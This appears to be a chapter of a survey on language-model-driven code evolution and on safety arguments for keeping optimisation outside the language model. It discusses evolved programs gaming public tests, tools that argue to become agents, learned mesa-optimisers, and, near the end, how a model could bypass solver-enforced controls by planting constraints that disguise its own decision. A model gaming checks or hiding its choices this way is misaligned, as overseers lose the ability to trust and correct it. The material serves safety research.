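AlphaEvolve produced a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Its language models improved a numerical search program through 15 successive changes, and that program found the method. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

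### A scheduling rule and a faster kernel

Google also used AlphaEvolve in its data centres, where a scheduler called Borg assigns jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of processor capacity cannot take more jobs, even if much of its memory is free. AlphaEvolve found a rule that rates each machine by two fractions. If c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory, the score is

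−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use similar fractions of both free resources. Suppose a job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on machine X, which scores −3. On machine Y, the job would take half of the free processor capacity but only a tenth of the free memory, so Y scores −5.8. The scheduler chooses X over Y, where memory might go to waste. A third machine on which the job would take a tenth of each resource scores −2.2, so the scheduler would choose it over both X and Y.

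AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator based on past workloads, and the researchers tested the rule on more recent ones. After Google introduced it across all its data centres, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise have stood idle.

The second result concerns a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training, and its speed depends on how it divides them into tiles. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing the tile size made the kernel 23% faster on average than a rule by Google's experts, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The overall saving is much smaller because the kernel probably takes up only about 5% of the training time.

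All these figures come from Google. Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve to businesses, repeats them, but that is not independent confirmation. Peran and colleagues point out that outside researchers cannot reproduce the production experiments without access to Google's systems.

### Open versions

Researchers outside Google can study the method through open systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve among those that followed AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve is designed to use fewer samples by rejecting variants that are too similar to earlier ones and learning which of several language models to call.

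*CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another open system and compares it with the others on nine problems. CodeEvolve beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six problems with the same budget. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of the nine, although the two systems' models and computing power could not be matched.

### Where the optimisation happens

These systems split the optimiser's job between the language model, which writes every candidate, and the evolutionary loop, which chooses the parents and keeps the best results. When the evolved program is itself a search algorithm, it also does part of that job.

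Novikov and colleagues tested each part of their system by removing it. When the language model always received the initial program, the evolutionary search became repeated sampling, and the system did worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. On matrix multiplication, using only a small language model also gave worse results, as did evolving a single function instead of the whole file.

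A baseline that always restarts from a weak initial program cannot build on its own progress, so a simple loop that keeps improving the best program so far would be a more demanding comparison. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) finds that simple methods do about as well as sophisticated ones in several domains. It also warns that an apparent advantage may come from the domain knowledge that people put into a system.

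*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four open systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Each run had 100 steps, and the tasks were mathematical problems and programming contests.

They first took 36 times when a run had reached a new best score and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Much of each breakthrough could therefore be reproduced from the prompt the loop had assembled, and the rest depended on a lucky sample.

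A second experiment used programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical problems. A language model identified the adjustable numbers in each program, and Bayesian optimisation then tried 24 settings. This improved 22 of 36 programs. Tuning also matched or beat the best score of the entire run for 13 of the 15 programs where the two were compared. In one run on a problem about placing points in a triangle, evolution reached 0.521 after all 100 steps, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

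On such problems, the language model apparently spends much of the later search adjusting numbers, which a numerical optimiser can do with far fewer calls. This supports GenControl's split between structure and numbers.

In the records of the runs, changes to numerical settings were the most common edits, but edits that added an outside software library were the most likely to raise the score. Such libraries often contain ready-made optimisers, so this is further evidence that the language model may have helped most when it delegated. The evidence is tentative because a language model labelled the edits, and its labels for library edits agreed poorly with a human's.

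The search was also wasteful. The best program in a run was typically only four to six edits away from the initial one, so most of the 100 steps did not contribute to it. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Some of these copies may have been useful, since undoing a bad change also restores old code.

### Solving a problem and improving a solution

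The choice of language model also matters, but the best problem-solver is not always the best at improving existing solutions. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that wrote the survey of evolutionary optimisation, ran 15 language models in the same simple evolutionary loop. They used eight tasks, two each in route planning, prompt writing, equation discovery and bin packing. Each run had 30 generations of ten candidates, and they ran each model twice on every task, for a total of 72,000 candidates.

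They measured problem-solving ability by asking each model for 12 solutions without feedback and taking the best. They measured refinement skill by counting how often a model's new candidate beat the parents in its prompt.

Models that solved problems well without feedback generally finished with better results, but there were large exceptions. When finding a route through 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral-7B started with similar results. Gemini improved steadily as its routes gradually became more alike, while Mistral kept producing very different routes but rarely improved on its best one so far.

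A language model's problem-solving ability and the average size of its changes together explained 20% of the variation in final results. Adding the refinement rate to the statistical model raised this to 37%, and problem-solving ability was then no longer statistically significant. The novelty of a language model's candidates did not predict the final result.

Part of this finding is almost true by definition, because a run with more improvements will usually end with a better score. An experiment with mixed models is stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues paired models with similar problem-solving ability but different refinement rates, and had the weaker refiner write some of the candidates. Results on route planning and bin packing got worse as the weaker refiner's share grew, but the effect on prompt writing was less consistent. They acknowledge, however, that swapping models may change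 more than skill at refinement.

The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were old by 2026, and the study evolved programs only in its two bin-packing tasks. It is probably still worth trying several models in a short search before paying for a long one, since short searches are cheap. Mistral-24B, a mid-sized model, gave some of the largest improvements for its price.

The results also suggest that the small steps Redko and colleagues observed can be useful. A model that stays close to the best candidate is poorly suited to finding an isolated optimum by itself, but it can work well inside a loop that supplies good starting points.

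### When a search pays for itself

The finished program needs no language model to run. If the search costs F and each use of the program saves s, the total savings equal the cost of the search after F/s uses.

Zhang and colleagues spent about US$500 on 72,000 calls, or 0.7 cents per call. At that price, the million calls in a FunSearch run would cost about US$7,000. If the alternative is to ask a language model where to put each item, at the same price per call, the evolved rule pays for itself after a million items, or ten of the largest Weibull problems.

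But best fit is free, so FunSearch's rule has to save enough bins to cover the cost of finding it. By the percentages in the table above, a job of 5,000 items that needs at least 1,000 bins would use about 1,040 with best fit and about 1,007 with FunSearch's rule. If a bin costs US$1, the rule saves US$33 per job and pays for itself after about 210 jobs. A small workshop might never reach that number, while a large warehouse could reach it in weeks.

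The calls to the language model may also be the smallest expense. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that these experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. If expert time adds US$50,000 to the cost of the bin-packing search, the break-even point rises to about 1,700 jobs. Evaluation can also add a lot to the bill. In AlphaEvolve, evaluating one candidate can take about 100 compute-hours, so 2,000 candidates at that rate would take 200,000 compute-hours.

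The cost of a search should include its failed runs. If only one run in 35 succeeds, as with the cap set, the expected cost of a success is 35 times the cost of a run. A mathematician may accept that for a result that needs to be found only once. Even a very expensive search for Google's scheduling rule would be worthwhile if the rule saved 0.7% of the company's computing resources every day.

### A fast evaluator that is hard to fool

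FunSearch typically used 150 processors to evaluate candidates. With that many, testing a million candidates would take under two hours at one second each, or about three months at 20 minutes each. AlphaEvolve can use slower tests because it needs far fewer candidates, but a program must still do the testing.

The score must also distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that this is difficult in theorem proving, because it is unclear how to score an incomplete proof. If the task is instead to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible, the score can be the number satisfied, which rises as attempts improve.

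Finally, the evaluator must measure what people want. If the evolved code did the whole packing and the evaluator only counted bins, a program that put every item into one bin would win. FunSearch prevents this because the skeleton checks whether an item fits and the evolved function only ranks the bins. Google's scheduling rule likewise ranks only machines that can run the job, and Karpathy put the evaluation code off limits to his agent.

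A system that evolves whole files needs stronger checks. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounds every number in a proposed method to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so a method that is only approximately right does not count. When AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for another Google kernel, a program compared the new code's outputs with the original's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

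Even a correct evaluator can reward the wrong program if it uses too few tests. In the programming contests that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the search used public tests, but a separate private set decided the result. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606. For two of the four systems, public scores rose while private results fell on at least 30% of the problems checked. The programs in effect gamed the public tests by fitting their peculiarities, although there is no evidence of a deliberate exploit. One of the optimisers that Chen and colleagues' agent wrote in advance failed in a similar way.

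The usual protection is to keep some tests out of the search, as Google did with recent workloads for the scheduler and half of the matrix shapes for the kernel. This works only if people use those tests sparingly. If they run the search 140 times and choose the winner by its score on those tests, the tests have become part of the search, and people need a new set to measure how good the winner is.

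## Safety arguments for keeping optimisation outside the language model

The cases so far compared direct and delegated optimisation mainly by accuracy and cost. Some safety researchers also favour dividing the work because a single system that sets its own goals, searches for plans and carries them out is hard to oversee, whereas people can limit and check the parts of a divided system separately. Most of them had far more powerful systems in mind than a language model with a solver, but today's controllers already offer a way to test their premises.

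### Services instead of a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of very advanced AI as Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of systems that each perform some kind of task. He objected to the habit of picturing it as one rational agent pursuing a goal. Some of the services may be agents, but he argued that people can choose whether to build agents and that AI can progress without them. In *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, Lee (2021) describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. A solver call fits this description well, since the solver takes one formulation, runs until it finishes or reaches its time limit, and returns an answer.

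Drexler's open agency model of 2023 applies the idea to consequential tasks, in which people provide guidance and AI systems do much of the planning and implementation. Each system has a specific role, with set inputs and a set range of actions. Suppose a city wants flood barriers. One system could propose several layouts, a second could estimate their costs and a third could look for flaws. The council would then choose a layout, and the system that proposed it would have no power to build the barriers.

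A service that plans well enough to be useful might be as hard to trust as a single agent. Drexler argues, without assuming that the services are weak, that systems with separate roles would find it hard to collude and that the conditions that make collusion hard are easy to set up. This argument matters much more when the services are themselves language models than when the service is an integer-programming solver, which has no aims to collude over.

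### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want safety to rest on a quantitative guarantee, because testers can always miss a serious failure. Their design has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
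- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a care robot, the world model might give the range of forces that each movement could exert on a patient's arm. The specification might set a limit of 20 newtons, and the verifier would have to show that no permitted movement could exert more than that.

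Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table lists some of the levels.

| Component | Low level | Higher level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
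| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties | 7: everything that people might want in any context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Even then, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the world model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, a policy proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000.

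The world may be too complex to model accurately enough for this approach. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. But it would not show that people can audit such models, because they cannot audit one inside a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when a model has to cover human behaviour. They propose specifying a set of things each person might do and requiring the verifier to check them all.

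The guarantee does not depend on the AI system's internal workings. A language model could therefore do all the searching, as long as nothing it proposes takes effect before passing the verifier. Kambhampati and colleagues divided the work this way, with a language model writing plans and the checker VAL accepting or rejecting them. This version of the safety case requires the checking to happen outside the model but allows the optimisation to happen inside it.

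### What became of the gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple, also known as davidad, launched the £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. In a 2024 note added to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he wrote that he still considered the programme an open agency architecture, the kind of system Drexler describes.

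ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let powerful AI act in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials only with mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for it, but cancelled this part of the programme in 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to expect many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without the programme's help. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected none of the applicants.

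Ammann (2026) reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, that the £18 million went to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. ARIA is accepting more proposals, for teams that would work in eight-week cycles while a partner organisation attacks each verified system. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

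In the revised plan, AI searches for a solution and a small trusted program checks it. Ammann's standard example is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that shows a system is stable because it always falls. Suppose a controller halves an error x at every step. Then V = x² falls to a quarter of its value each time, whatever the starting error, which proves that the error shrinks towards zero. Finding such a function for a power grid may be very hard, but checking one that an AI system has found takes far less work.

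Some evidence suggests that proofs of this kind hold up in practice. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with system size, and the programme is betting that AI can change this.

A proof covers every case, so it is harder to game than the public tests that some evolved programs overfitted. But a proof can still certify the wrong thing. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine closely.

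### What the argument assumes

The safety case for separating the optimiser from the language model has three premises. The objective is written down, so people can inspect it before the search begins. The optimiser has no objective that lasts beyond the current call. Someone can check the output before it takes effect.

The integer program for the three-item packing problem satisfies these premises almost perfectly. Its objective is one line long, the solver stops when it has an answer, and anyone can check that answer by adding up the weights. A molecule generator also has a written objective, but checking its output may take weeks of laboratory work. A robot policy trained by reinforcement learning is an even harder case, because the written reward used in training may not describe what the policy learned to pursue.

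### A strong search finds the mistake

A better optimiser can make an error in the formulation more harmful. If the bag's weight limit is entered as 11 instead of 10, seven packings satisfy the faulty limit, and two of them, A with B and A with C, are too heavy for the real bag. Picking one of the seven at random would give an overweight bag 29% of the time, but an exact solver would give one every time, because those two packings have the highest value.

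Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A simple measure of harm may match people's judgement well in ordinary situations but fail when a system optimises for it. As with the robot rewards, this can happen even when the search works perfectly.

One safety argument depends partly on the difference between a safety specification and a reward. A reward may have no upper limit, in which case an optimiser can always increase it by pushing further. A safety specification must be possible to satisfy completely, and once it is satisfied, further optimisation gains nothing. For example, once a robot stays below its force limit, pressing more gently does not satisfy the specification any better.

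This helps only if the limit rules out the dangerous outcomes. In the packing example, the solver could also fully satisfy the weight limit it was given, but the objective still created pressure to break the real one. The researchers suggest conservative specifications that rule out some safe options as well as unsafe ones. Someone unsure of the bag's true capacity might enter 9 as the limit, but the best packing would then be worth 30 instead of 48.

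They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too, and that AI can help by criticising a specification or finding cases where two versions disagree. Both points are fair, although the first is no evidence that people can write good specifications. Their less ambitious examples are more convincing, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its manufacturer needs a list of forbidden sequences, not a general definition of harm.

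### Competition from agents

Even if separation is safer, people may not choose it. Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, discusses a proposal to confine AI to tasks such as prediction and have people approve and carry out every action. He argues that such "tool AIs" will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than "agent AIs", which act for themselves and learn how to learn. Companies that require human approval would then lose to competitors that do not. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are already building agents because their users want them.

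Drexler's services partly answer Gwern's argument, since customers can buy an agent for one job without handing all their decisions to it. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that verified systems can remain competitive. So far, events have supported Gwern's argument. ARIA had hoped to show that its gatekeeper was much less risky than a general-purpose chatbot, on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA now writes that the pace of progress has proved that assumption false.

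Gwern's distinction between tools and agents differs from the distinction between direct and delegated optimisation. An autonomous agent can call a solver without human approval, and competition encourages this when the solver is faster and more accurate. In AgenticBBO-Bench, for example, handing off to TuRBO avoided most of the language model calls without reducing performance. Competition therefore puts much more pressure on developers to drop human approval and strict limits on the controller than to drop external optimisers.

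*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool asked for the best plan using the available resources may propose that it be allowed to act as an agent, since the AI system is itself one of those resources and perhaps the most capable. A conventional solver can propose this only if the formulation contains a variable for it, but a language model that writes the formulation, or plans in ordinary prose, does not have this restriction.

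### Optimisers that training produces

Separation also assumes that engineers know where the optimiser is. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that training could unintentionally produce an optimiser inside a neural network.

They use a narrower definition of "optimiser" than the one used for the cases above. An optimiser in this sense searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition depends on how the system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap was optimised by its designer to keep water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser itself because it doesn't search for anything.

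Training is a search over a network's weights, so the training algorithm is an optimiser, called the base optimiser. If the trained network also searches according to an objective, it is a *mesa-optimiser*, and that objective is its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training, so the two may differ.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that seeks red things would score just as well in training as one that seeks doors. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the intended one on the training data but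 not everywhere.

If a controller were a mesa-optimiser, giving it a solver would not remove its mesa-objective. The controller could write formulations that served this objective, and the solver would optimise them. An external optimiser can also have a mesa-objective if it is a trained network, such as a robot policy. A branch-and-bound solver has none, because programmers wrote its search procedure and the formulation supplies its objective.

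A language model that overrides a solver has chosen the answer, but it is not necessarily a mesa-optimiser, which is a learned model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some objective. It may be following a learned habit, such as preferring batch sizes that are powers of two. Good plans don't prove that the model is a mesa-optimiser either, because only its internal workings could show whether it searched for them.

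### Evidence from small transformers

Hubinger and colleagues could already cite research in which recurrent neural networks had learned optimisation algorithms. Later evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) trained very small transformers on linear regression. Each prompt gave pairs of x and y that followed a new linear rule, and the network had to predict y for one more x.

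Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new x is 3. Gradient descent could start with a slope of 0 and take one step to reduce the squared error. With a step size of 0.2, the new slope is 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the prediction is 6.

A simplified attention layer, the transformer's basic component, can reach the same answer without explicitly calculating a slope. It multiplies the new x by each earlier x to measure how well they match, then uses each result to weight the corresponding y. Adding the weighted values and multiplying the total by 0.2 gives 0.2 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 6. The two calculations agree for any numbers. When the researchers trained a single layer of this kind, its predictions closely matched those of one gradient step.

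The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a network whose calculation amounts to a step of optimisation. It is weak evidence for the kind of mesa-optimisation that worries Hubinger and colleagues, because the layer applies a fixed formula without comparing alternatives, and its "objective" is only to fit the numbers in the prompt. Large language models have many more layers, use a more complicated form of attention and learn from text, so the experiment does not show that they work the same way or have objectives about the world outside the prompt.

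Dalrymple and colleagues' guarantee would hold even if large models turn out to search internally, because the verifier checks only what the system does. The guarantee fails where the specification has a gap, and a mesa-optimiser with the wrong objective might be especially good at finding such gaps.

### Offering a solver and enforcing its use

Most current systems let the language model use an optimiser but do not require it to. Centaur's language model routinely overrode its optimiser, and agents in AgenticBBO-Bench often searched with their own Python code instead of the tools provided. This is not necessarily dangerous, and some of it improved results. But a safety case cannot assume that a choice came from the optimiser just because one was available.

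The software around the language model has to enforce the separation by restricting which answers can take effect. The model could submit a formulation but not run other code, and a program would send the solver's answer directly to whatever carries it out. The model could still compare candidates in its reasoning text, or perhaps internally, but it could not replace the solver's answer with its own.

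The language model could still get around this by putting the answer in the formulation. If it added the constraint a = 1 to the packing problem, the system's records would show a successful solver call, even though the language model had made the decision.

Drossman and colleagues gave their school-scheduling agent fixed tools, but these have the same weakness, because one of them let the agent require a particular start time for a school. Requiring a time for one school cuts the number of possible schedules from 59,049 to 19,683, and requiring one for each of the ten schools leaves the solver only one schedule.

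A stricter system could accept only constraints that a user has approved, or solve the problem again without the language model's additions and report how much the answer changes. In the packing example, the second solution would be worth 48 instead of 30, which would show the effect of a = 1. This check needs a trusted original formulation, so a person still has to read the formulation if the language model wrote that as well.
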